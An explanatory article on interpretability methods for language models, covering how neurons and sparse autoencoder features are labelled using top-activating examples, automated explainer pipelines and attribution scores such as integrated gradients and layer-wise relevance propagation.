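# Labelling neurons and sparse autoencoder features with activation maximisation and attribution scores

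## Units inside a language model and what it means to name one

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. To make each prediction, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, which training leaves unnamed. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those values do. One routine task in the field is labelling, in which a researcher, or now more often a second language model, writes a short description of a single element of the network. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of this work, gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as typical descriptions.

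The evidence for such a label comes largely from two procedures. Activation maximisation means finding the inputs on which an element's value is highest, usually by searching a large collection of text. An attribution score measures how much the element contributed to one chosen output on one input. The elements are mostly neurons, sparse autoencoder features and transcoder features. They share enough structure to be called by one name, unit, and that structure is easiest to see in a neuron.

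### The residual stream and the neuron

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text, and a stack of layers modifies these vectors in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, which works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Layers pass information to later layers through the residual stream, which does no processing itself.

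The feed-forward block also comes apart into a sum. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write its output for a stream vector $x$ as

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i = \sum_i m_i v_i .$$

Here $k_i$ and $v_i$ are vectors that stay fixed after training, and $f$ is a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each term of the sum is one neuron. The dot product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how far the current stream vector points along the neuron's input direction, and $f$ turns that into the activation $m_i$, which varies from token to token. The activation scales the output direction $v_i$, and the result is added to the stream. In newer models such as Llama 3.1, a second input-dependent term multiplies the activation, but the result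 is still one number scaling one direction. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often study, has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total, and a residual stream only 768 numbers wide.

A neuron in this sense is a coordinate of the hidden layer, measured after the non-linearity. The function $f$ acts on each of these coordinates separately, which gives some reason to expect a single one to have a meaning. There is much less reason to expect this of a single coordinate of the residual stream or of the block's summed output, because one could rotate the stream, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and obtain a model that behaves identically. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared hidden activations with block outputs on a grammar task in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the smallest set of elements that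 would reproduce the model's choice of verb form, and needed about a hundred times fewer elements with hidden activations.

### From an output direction to a list of tokens

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final stream vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, apart from a normalisation step just before the unembedding. A neuron's direct contribution to the logit of token $w$ is $m_i\,(e_w \cdot v_i)$, where $e_w$ is the row for $w$. Geva and colleagues point out that only $m_i$ depends on the input, so $e_w \cdot v_i$ is fixed once the model is trained.

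Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on some token, and its output direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the row for "tea" and −0.2 with the row for "the". The neuron then adds 1.5 to the logit for "tea" and subtracts 0.6 from the logit for "the". If nothing else changed, this would multiply the odds of "tea" against "the" by $e^{2.1}$, or roughly eight.

Vocabulary projection is this calculation for the whole vocabulary at once, with the activation left out: multiply the unit's output direction by the unembedding matrix and sort the tokens by score. The top of the list shows what the unit promotes and the bottom what it suppresses. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, use the form

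$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v),$$

with $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix and the model's final normalisation applied to the direction first. The method requires one matrix multiplication and no text at all. One GPT-2 neuron in the sample of Geva and colleagues has "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" among its top tokens. Most lists are less tidy. Their annotators, graduate students in language processing, could connect 37% of the top tokens of GPT-2 neurons with some recognisable concept, against 16% for random vectors with matching statistics. So the projection does pick up something real, though for well over half the tokens no one found a pattern.

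The calculation also follows only the direct path from the unit to the logits. Every later layer can read the same direction from the residual stream and use it in other computations, and these indirect paths may account for most of the effect of a unit early in the network.

### Units with several meanings

Labelling a unit assumes that there is one thing to describe, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to two or more unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons with a single clean meaning seem to be rare in large language models. They offer the superposition hypothesis as an explanation, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly.

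In the simplest case, one dimension stores two concepts, A as a positive value and B as a negative one. Replacing negative values with zero recovers A, and flipping the sign first recovers B. Both results are correct whenever only one concept is present, but when A and B occur together they partly cancel and both results are wrong. If each is present on one token in a hundred, independently of the other, they occur together on only one token in ten thousand, so the arrangement doubles what the dimension can store with few errors. It is useless if each concept is present half the time.

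Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in very small networks trained on artificial data. Given five concepts and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important concepts when all five were usually present. As they made the concepts rarer, it began to store the others too, at first in such opposite pairs and later in more elaborate arrangements. They call it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks. If it does, we should expect polysemantic neurons. A concept's direction will usually have a component along many neurons, so each neuron becomes active for every concept whose direction has a positive component along it, even if those concepts are unrelated.

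### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If concepts are directions and the neurons are the wrong axes, the obvious remedy is to look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train for this purpose on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $a$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

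$$a = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert a \rVert_1 .$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term penalises the total size of the activations, so training favours reconstructing each vector from a few active entries and leaving the rest at zero. The constant $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Later designs often enforce sparsity through the function $\sigma$, for example by keeping only the largest few entries.

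Each dictionary entry is a feature. The literature also uses "feature" for a property of the input that the model represents, and researchers hope each dictionary entry will match one. Like a neuron, a feature has an activation on each token and a fixed direction. The feature adds this direction, its column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, to the reconstruction. The same vocabulary projection applies to that column.

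A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it is trained to produce a feed-forward block's output from the block's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed it in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* so that a sparse network could replace the block's computation, whereas an SAE only redescribes a vector the model has already computed.

One good feature found by Cunningham and colleagues fires almost only on apostrophes. When they subtracted it from the residual stream, the logit that fell most was for "s", the token that follows an apostrophe in "let's" or in a possessive. The same dictionary had two other apostrophe features, one for endings such as "'ll" and one for endings such as "n't", so the label "apostrophes" would not distinguish the three. Training a dictionary also doesn't guarantee that each feature has a single meaning. Another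 feature in that work was automatically described as "the number '5'", with weaker activation on personal names and some nouns.

SAEs have other drawbacks. Their reconstruction is never exact, and the remaining error has no label. A concept may split across several features, or a specific feature may absorb cases that a more general one should have covered. Arora and colleagues argue from these defects, and from their own measurements, that researchers gave up on neurons too early. On the grammar task, with a better attribution method, around 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, which put neurons on a par with SAE features. This is a good reason to keep labelling neurons, but it doesn't show that each of the 200 has one meaning. A neuron can have a single clear role in short sentences about parents and managers and fire on quite different things elsewhere.

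### What a label can claim

Each of these units has an input side and an output side. For a neuron, these are the vectors $k_i$ and $v_i$; for a feature, they are its encoder row and decoder column. The architecture doesn't require the two to match. Cunningham and colleagues constrained them to be identical, partly to avoid choosing which was the feature's real direction, but most later SAEs let them differ. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes using their dot product to check a feature's quality, on the conjecture that features scoring near or below zero are artefacts of training. The score has a correlation of 0.32 with how well automatic labels fit, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

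Someone who writes a short label for a unit may therefore be making any of three claims, or all of them at once:

- the unit fires on X;
- the unit pushes the output towards Y;
- the model uses the unit to do Z.

Suppose a unit in a model's middle layers has its highest activations on business letters, all on the name of the month in the date at the top. Its output direction, projected onto the vocabulary, promotes year numbers, which come next in the date. But a dozen other units also promote year numbers there, and setting this one to zero hardly changes the prediction. The effect appears two paragraphs later, where the letter asks for payment within thirty days and the model has to give the deadline. An attention head in a later layer uses the unit's output direction to find the date, and without it the model gets the deadline wrong. "Months", "years" and "position of the letter's date"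 are all defensible labels for this unit, but a reader given only one of them would guess the other two wrongly.

In real units, too, the inputs that activate a unit can differ from the outputs it promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires on sentences about business and financial competition and promotes words related to war. Only the two facts together suggest "trade war" and "bidding war". In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) report a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, whose actual effect differs even from its vocabulary projection. The feature fires on the word "primary", and its projection lists variants of "primary". When they forced its activation to a very high value, the model produced "school" repeatedly, as though the preceding word had been "primary". The later layers had used the feature's direction as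 information about the input.

Some of what a unit does cannot be described in terms of tokens. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 to pick out features whose output directions should alter where the next layer's attention goes. They then set each feature to zero in turn, on text where it was active. For features that should affect where a position directs its own attention, the median change was between 43 and 2,161 times that from removing a comparison feature, which was of similar size and active on the same token but had not been picked out using the weights. Liu and Deng note that a feature can have a precise role of this sort without corresponding to any recognisable word in its input or output.

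A unit's high activations show what excites it, but not whether the model uses them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Huang and others, which found that neurons labelled from their activations lacked causal influence on the concepts in those labels. An attribution score measures a unit's contribution to an output without showing what the unit responds to. For example, a model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and a high score for a neuron means it helped produce that preference. The score would be the same whether the neuron responds to plural nouns, to words for family members or to the second word of a sentence.

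## Top-activating examples as evidence for a label

If $a(t)$ is the highest activation that a unit reaches on any token of a text $t$, activation maximisation is the search for

$$t^{*} = \arg\max_{t}\; a(t) .$$

The search for inputs that most strongly activate a unit can cover every possible sequence of tokens, in which case an optimiser has to construct the best one, or a fixed collection of real passages, which a program only has to rank. Researchers have relied heavily on optimisation for image models, but for language models they mostly rank passages from a dataset. The highest-ranked passages are the unit's top-activating examples.

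### Constructing a text or searching for one

Optimisation suits images because the brightness of a pixel can change by any small amount. The researcher starts from random noise, calculates how a slight change in each pixel would affect the activation, shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Tokens are discrete, so the researcher cannot change "tea" slightly to raise the activation. The researcher can instead optimise the continuous vectors that the model uses to represent tokens, but the activation may drop sharply once the nearest real tokens replace them.

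Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, searched over tokens directly. They adapted a method that other researchers had developed for finding prompts that make a chatbot misbehave. Without any constraint such a search produces gibberish, so their objective also rewards natural text:

$$L_\lambda(t) = a(t) - \lambda\, H(t) .$$

Here $H(t)$ is the average cross-entropy, a measure of how unlikely each token is under a language model given the tokens before it, and $\lambda$ sets how much naturalness counts. The algorithm keeps one twelve-token prompt for each of eight values of $\lambda$. At each step it uses the gradient of the objective to list 512 promising replacements for every token position. It then makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with a single token replaced, runs the model on all of them, and keeps the best variant for each $\lambda$.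 After 300 steps, the prompts range from fairly natural text with moderate activations to nonsense with very high activations.

Thompson and colleagues' main example is a neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an open model. It responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", to misspellings such as "exmaple", and to combinations such as "ie for example" that almost never occur in real text. They compared optimised prompts with the top 64 passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection. When both were about as natural as ordinary writing, the optimised prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the passages. The odd combinations suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases separately and adds up those responses.

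The same neuron also shows that a single run of the method can be misleading. Its activation can reach 5 on many prompts that have nothing to do with examples, and the pattern becomes clear only above 5. Sixty runs from different random starting points ended with maximum activations from 2.4 to 10.2, so someone who ran the search once might have seen only prompts from the range where the neuron has no obvious meaning. *ADAPT* (2026), a more recent attempt at the same problem, reports that larger naturalness penalties made the optimiser less successful across the whole set of features it tested.

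Optimisation is also slow when there are many units to label. One run took about 200 seconds on a single graphics card, and the total time grows in proportion to the number of units. At that speed, one run for each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would take nearly three years. Searching a dataset takes the same time however many units there are, since a single pass of the model over the text yields the activations of every unit. It may also work about as well on ordinary language. When Thompson and colleagues tried to match random directions in the residual stream using only reasonably natural prompts, a scan of 100 million tokens did slightly better than optimisation. Optimisation is therefore most useful for studying a few units closely, especially where rare or adversarial inputs matter.

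### From top passages to an automatic label

A ranking of passages is not yet a label, and nobody can read the top passages of several hundred thousand units. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the task to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, and had it label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it in *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the procedure has five steps:

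1. Run the model over 50,000 texts and record each neuron's activation on every token.
2. For each neuron, keep the 20 texts on which it is most active.
3. Show these texts to an explainer model, with the activation beside each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask for a short label.
4. Give the label to another model, the simulator, which has to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text without seeing the true values.
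5. Score the label by the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator. For each token, the simulator assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and the predicted activation is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The correlation between predicted and true activations is 1 when they rise and fall exactly in step, and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

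Suppose a neuron has activation 8 on "due" in "Your second essay is due on Friday morning", 2 on the following "on", and 0 elsewhere. A simulator given the label "deadlines" might predict 8 for "due", 4 each for "on", "Friday" and "morning", 2 each for "essay" and "is", and 0 for the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.81 with the true activations. Given the label "days and times", it might predict 8 for "Friday" and "morning" and 0 for everything else, which gives −0.27. Both labels fit the passage as a whole, so only the activations on individual tokens separate them. Correlation ignores absolute size, so a simulator that predicted half the true value for every token would still score 1.

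The choice of test passages matters a good deal because most neurons are rarely active, and a random sample of text may contain hardly any activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. The top passages ensure some activity, and the random ones lower the scores of labels that are too broad. Neither contains much of the neuron's moderate activity. A more demanding check replaces the real activations in the model with the simulated ones and measures the change in its output. Bills and colleagues used this check on a smaller scale and found the correlation between simulated and real activations a reasonable substitute.

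Most labels scored badly. According to OpenAI's announcement, published under the same title, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 labels (about 0.3%) scored 0.8 or more. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons* reports that 5,203 of them, or 1.7%, scored above 0.7. The average score was 0.151. Scores were lower in later layers and much lower when the model under study was larger. OpenAI also says that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting".

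A low score can mean that GPT-4 wrote a poor label or that no short label fits the neuron. Both seem to have played a part. Human labels were better than GPT-4's, and scores improved when GPT-4 could generate counterexamples and revise its label after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Bills and colleagues also tried changing the unit instead of the label, starting from random directions in layer 10 and repeatedly adjusting each one to fit its own label better. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The gap exaggerates the difference because the procedure optimises the same score used to evaluate it, but it does show that the same explainer could score much higher on units that are easier to describe.

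Feldhus and Kopf object that the simulator is itself a model nobody fully understands, so a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns rather than the quality of the label. Huang and others tested the GPT-4 labels without a simulator in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They treated each label as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts about a concept and on no others. Under this strict reading, even GPT-4's highest-confidence labels had high error rates.

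### Later versions of the pipeline

Later work kept the overall design and improved its parts. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all the feed-forward neurons of Llama 3.1 8B using a mixture of web text and chat conversations. Neurons in this model can have negative or positive activations, so they collected passages for each extreme and labelled the two sets separately. The two extremes are sometimes related. For example, one neuron has its most negative activations on places in the Pacific Northwest and its most positive ones on words such as "east" and "Eastern".

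The explainer marks the most active tokens in the text itself, which worked better than listing tokens and numbers in a long column. The largest gain came from writing many candidate labels for each neuron and keeping the highest-scoring one. One neuron's top passages include a notice to shareholders in capitals, a Russian sentence about datasets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. The candidate "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while one listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Someone reading the passages for their subject matter would probably have missed the shared word fragments.

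Choi and colleagues made all this scoring affordable by training a small model to act as the simulator, which brought the total cost to about five cents a neuron. On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic labels averaged 0.61 and a human expert's labels averaged 0.55. With a simulator that had no special training, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic labels scored higher with both simulators, but their average depended so much on the simulator that scores from different simulators are not comparable. The rise from the 0.151 of Bills and colleagues is therefore not a straightforward measure of progress. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator may learn links between a label's wording and a neuron's activations that no human reader would see.

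Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, concentrated on SAE features and on the choice of examples. They showed the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each and compared three ways of choosing them: taking only the top-activating passages, sampling at random from all passages on which the feature was active, and taking examples from each tenth of the activation range. They tested each label on 100 passages on which the feature was inactive and 100 on which it was active, with ten of the active passages from each tenth of the range. Another model used the label to tell active from inactive cases, which takes much less compute than scoring by simulation.

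Labels based on the top passages alone had the lowest average accuracy. They were better at ruling out passages on which the feature was inactive, but they missed more of the active ones, especially those with weaker activation. The labels were accurate about the passages the explainer had seen but too narrow for the rest. Paulo and colleagues point out that they would not have seen this if they had tested the labels only on highly activating passages, as earlier evaluations did.

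Sampling more widely, however, can produce labels too broad to be useful. One label from the pipeline begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which would fit almost any English sentence. For a feature with one clear meaning and some noise at low activations, the top passages may well give the better label. For a feature that responds to several things, a narrow label is wrong and a broad one is vague, and no choice of sample can fix that as long as the explainer has to write a single description. Labels from Llama 3.1 70B, the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human scored about the same, so with explainers this capable, the evidence limited the labels more than the explainer's ability did.

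### One unit, several corpora

All of these methods rely on the top passages in one collection of text being typical of what the unit responds to. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT, an older Google model that represents whole sentences and does not generate text, on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a separate random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They recorded a vector of 768 numbers from the final layer for each sentence. For each position in the vector, they then looked at the sentences with the highest values within each source.

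The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 all asked about the meaning of a song, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie out of a case or pocket. Each list would have persuaded most readers that the neuron had a clear meaning, but the three lists suggest different labels.

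To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators groups of ten sentences and asked whether they shared a pattern. Each group contained the top sentences for one of the 768 numbers, the top sentences for a random direction in the same space, or a random selection of sentences. The annotators knew which of the four text sources the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or a random selection. Two annotators judged each group, and both saw a pattern in 20 of the 25 groups for single numbers, 27 of the 33 for random directions, and 4 of the 29 random selections. The annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns for a single number across the four sources.

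The result for random directions seems to me the more troubling one.

The top-activating sentences for random directions looked as meaningful as those for the model's own coordinates, although random directions have no particular role in the model. A clear pattern in a unit's top passages is therefore weak evidence that the unit is special, unless random directions in the same space show fewer patterns.

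Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect to how BERT's sentence vectors are arranged. Similar sentences have similar vectors and form clusters, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours that resemble one another. Each source also occupies its own region of the space, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's source from its vector alone. The sentences furthest along the same direction therefore fall in different clusters in different sources. Annotators also contributed to the effect, since some reported patterns far more readily than others.

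Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some evidence that directions in BERT can have a stable meaning. For common words, they checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as one of the 768 numbers increased. This held for 23 to 30% of word-number pairs within a single dataset and for 1.9% across all four datasets. The 1.9% is a small share, but far more than chance would produce. They advise checking a proposed meaning on several datasets.

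It is unclear how far the finding applies to current labels. Bolukbasi and colleagues call the 768 numbers neurons, but they are coordinates of the final layer's output rather than of a feed-forward block's hidden layer, so there was less reason to expect them to have individual meanings. Top-activating examples may be better evidence for SAE features, which are inactive on most tokens, but the examples still depend on the corpus. Paulo and colleagues used a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B and found that, on average, 15% of the features in a layer never activated in 10 million tokens of web text. With text closer to the model's training data, the share fell to 1%.

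Pooling several sources into one large corpus only partly solves the problem. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from two sources, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one source had a higher activation than any from the other, so a combined top ten would have hidden one of the two patterns. Ranking each source separately shows both patterns.

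### What the top passages leave out

The top passages show a very small part of a unit's activity. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 will be active about a million times in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, and 20 passages show 0.002% of those cases. A larger corpus makes the selection more extreme. On any one token, a strong activation has a larger direct effect than a weak one, which is a reasonable defence of looking at the extremes. But weak activations can add up to more than strong ones. For example, 20 tokens with activation 10 total 200, while 10,000 tokens with activation 1 total 10,000.

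Choi and colleagues ran into this problem. Some of the neurons that contributed most to an answer they wanted to explain had activations below the range that their labels describe. They also found neurons that had labels about the Bible but were active on text with no biblical content. If such a neuron affects an answer about arithmetic, its label gives the reader a false explanation.

The passages also don't show which words caused the activation. A highlighted token marks where the activation occurred, but the cause may lie several words back. Thompson and colleagues looked for causes by replacing each token of a prompt with 32 alternatives and measuring how far the activation fell. A neuron in layer 2 depended on the last few tokens, while one in layer 17 depended much more on earlier ones. If the explainer sees only 32 tokens, the passage may not include the word that caused the activation,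 and Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to describe features with long-range triggers poorly.

The top-activating passages also do not show how the model uses the unit. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, whose output later layers might use to capitalise the next word or to help count sentences.

### Why researchers still start here

Despite these gaps, most labelling methods still begin with top-activating examples. The search requires no prior guess about what the unit means, and it works the same way for neurons, SAE features and transcoder features. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels for a million features at only $200. The passages are real text, so anyone who doubts a label can read them and propose another. Bills and colleagues also got better labels from highly activating passages than from random ones. A wider sample includes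 weak activations, whose pattern, if there is one, is harder for the explainer to see.

Newer methods therefore tend to add other evidence to the top passages. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, a labelling method on a public site for browsing features, shows the explainer 24 tokens around each maximum and the ten tokens that the unit promotes most. *NeuronScope* (2026), designed for neurons with several meanings, still takes its first hypotheses from highly activating passages, then splits them into separate meanings and revises each description against the neuron's measured activations. Other methods still search a dataset but rank the passages by the unit's relevance to the model's output instead of its activation.

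## Attribution scores as evidence that a unit mattered

The mathematics behind attribution scores can answer three different questions about a unit, and it is easy to mix them up. Suppose a model reads "With her scones she always has a cup of" and predicts "tea", and some unit is active on the final "of". An attribution can run

- from the output back to the unit: did the unit matter for "tea" here?
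- from the unit back to the input words: did "scones" drive its activation, or did "cup"?
- from the unit forward to the candidate next words: which tokens did it push up or down?

What activates a unit, which outputs it promotes and how much it contributes to a particular prediction are largely independent. A unit may be activated by "scones" and promote "tea", "jam" and "butter", yet contribute almost nothing to the prediction of "tea" because its activation is weak. Highlighted text is a common source of confusion because the highlighting usually shows how much each word affected the output, not how much it affected a particular unit. If "scones" is highlighted, the word mattered for "tea", but perhaps through other units. To find what drove a particular unit, the calculation has to start from that unit's activation.

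The direction also determines how much computation is needed. A backward pass computes the rate of change of one number with respect to everything that went into it, so one pass from the logit for "tea" covers every unit in the model, and one pass from a unit's activation covers every input word. Measuring a unit's effect on the output involves tens of thousands of logits, and a backward pass covers only one of them at a time. Vocabulary projection estimates the effect on all of them with little computation, but only along the direct path that skips all later layers.

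### Activation times gradient

Let $T$ be the target, for example the logit for "tea", and let $a_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ on one token. The simplest score is

$$s_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial a_i} .$$

The gradient $\partial T/\partial a_i$ is the rate at which the target $T$ changes with the activation $a_i$. Multiplying it by the activation estimates how far $T$ would fall if the activation were set to zero. The estimate extrapolates from the slope at the actual activation, so it is exact if $T$ is linear between zero and that activation, but may be wrong otherwise. A negative score means that, by this estimate, the unit lowered $T$.

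An SAE feature affects the reconstructed vector only through its decoder direction $d_i$. Raising its activation by a small amount $\delta$ moves the vector by $\delta d_i$, so by the chain rule

$$s_i = a_i\,(d_i \cdot g),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $T$ with respect to the vector that the SAE reconstructs. One backward pass gives $g$, and a multiplication by the decoder matrix then gives the score of every feature. The formula also holds for a neuron or a transcoder feature, with its own output direction in place of $d_i$ and the gradient taken where the feed-forward block adds its output to the stream. In the last layer $g$ is simply the token's row of the unembedding matrix, apart from normalisation, and the score reduces to the direct contribution to a logit. In earlier layers $g$ also includes the effects that pass through later layers.

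Suppose the residual stream in the "scones" example has only two numbers. The gradient is (1.0, 0.8) for the "tea" logit and (0.9, −0.7) for the "coffee" logit, so the gradient for "tea" minus "coffee" is (0.1, 1.5). Unit A responds to hot drinks and unit B to British food.

| Unit | Activation | Output direction | Score for "tea" | Score for "coffee" | Score for "tea" minus "coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
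| A | 8 | (0.5, 0) | 4.00 | 3.60 | 0.40 |
| B | 2 | (0.2, 0.6) | 1.36 | −0.48 | 1.84 |

Unit A is four times as active as unit B, but B contributes more than four times as much to the preference for "tea" over "coffee", because A raises the logits of both drinks almost equally. If the target is the "tea" logit alone, A has the higher score. Both attribution rankings are correct, since one helps explain why the model predicted "tea" rather than "coffee" and the other why it gave "tea" a high logit. Experiments often use a logit difference as the target because it cancels contributions shared by the plausible answers.

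### The part that no feature explains

If $\epsilon$ is an SAE's reconstruction error, the real vector $x$ minus the reconstruction, and $b$ is the decoder's constant term, then

$$g \cdot x = \sum_i s_i + g \cdot b + g \cdot \epsilon .$$

The last term is the error's own attribution score. In the example, an error of (0.3, −0.4) would have a score of −0.57 for "tea" minus "coffee". This is larger in magnitude than unit A's score, but the error has no unit to label.

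Researchers usually keep the error as an extra element with its own score. Arora and colleagues searched for the circuit behind their grammar task, a small set of units sufficient for the behaviour, and included the error whenever its score passed the threshold they used for features. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) studied a similar circuit in Pythia-70M, a very small open model. Removing the errors of the residual-stream SAEs severely damaged the circuit's performance, while removing those of the attention and feed-forward SAEs did less harm. A list of high-scoring features with clear labels can therefore omit something the model needs, and only the error's score will show the omission.

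### Averaging the gradient along a path

The gradient at one point can poorly predict the effect of removing a unit. Suppose the target rises one for one with a unit's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays constant. At an activation of 3, the gradient is zero, so activation times gradient is also zero, although setting the unit to zero would lower the target by 1.

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the slope over a path from a baseline activation $a'_i$ to the actual one:

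$$s_i = (a_i - a'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial T}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{a' + \alpha(a - a')} d\alpha .$$

With a baseline of zero, the slope in the example is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is one third. Multiplying by 3 gives the correct answer of 1. If the path moves all the units of a layer together, their scores add up to the total change in the target. A program approximates the integral by taking the slope at several points. Arora et al. and Jafari et al. both used ten points, which requires ten backward passes, while activation times gradient requires one.

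The baseline can be zero or the unit's activation on a second text. Arora and colleagues paired "The parents" with "The parent" and asked which neurons accounted for the difference between "are" and "is". A neuron equally active on both texts scores zero in this comparison, even if the model could not produce a verb without it. With a zero baseline, it could score highly. Paired texts allow a more specific question, but someone has to write them, and many behaviours outside a template have no obvious second text. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a zero baseline and no pairs.

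### Relevance that adds up

In deep networks, gradients are also noisy, because the slope can change sharply between inputs that hardly differ. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids relying on a single slope through the whole network by dividing up the output value layer by layer, working backwards. At each layer, it splits each unit's share of this value, called its relevance, among the unit's inputs in proportion to what they contributed.

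If an element is the sum 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 and has relevance 8, its inputs receive 6, 4 and −2. For a linear layer with weights $W_{ji}$, inputs $x_i$ and outputs $z_j$, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j ,$$

where the tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Apart from $\varepsilon$ and any constant terms in the layer, which absorb some relevance, the total stays the same:

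$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} .$$

The conservation property means that the relevance scores in a layer add up to the output being explained, which keeps every score on the output's scale. If the output is a logit of 12, a neuron with relevance 3 accounts for a quarter of the total. Some scores can be negative, so the positive ones can add up to more than 12.

Conservation alone doesn't make a score correct, since giving all 8 to the first input in the example would also preserve the total. Each sharing rule must also reflect the operation it applies to, and there is little dispute that the rule for linear layers does. Without $\varepsilon$, that rule gives the same result as activation times gradient, but the two methods differ at the non-linear steps. A function that acts on one number at a time, like the one inside a neuron, has a single input, so LRP gives that input all the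 relevance. In the flat-slope example, LRP would therefore give the unit a score of 1, the same as integrated gradients, in a single backward pass.

### Rules for a transformer

The standard rules don't work well for three other operations in a transformer. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule for each.

Attention uses a softmax to convert match scores between tokens into weights that add up to 1. If $x_i$ is a match score, $s_i$ here is its weight, and $R_i^{\text{out}}$ is the relevance that arrives at that weight, then the match score receives

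$$R_i = x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big) .$$

A softmax turns match scores of 2 and 0, for example, into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight receives a relevance of 1 and the second receives none, the first match score gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second gets nothing. The remaining 0.76 goes to a constant term and is not passed further back. Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss because a softmax returns equal weights even when every match score is zero, so part of its output does not come from the match scores.

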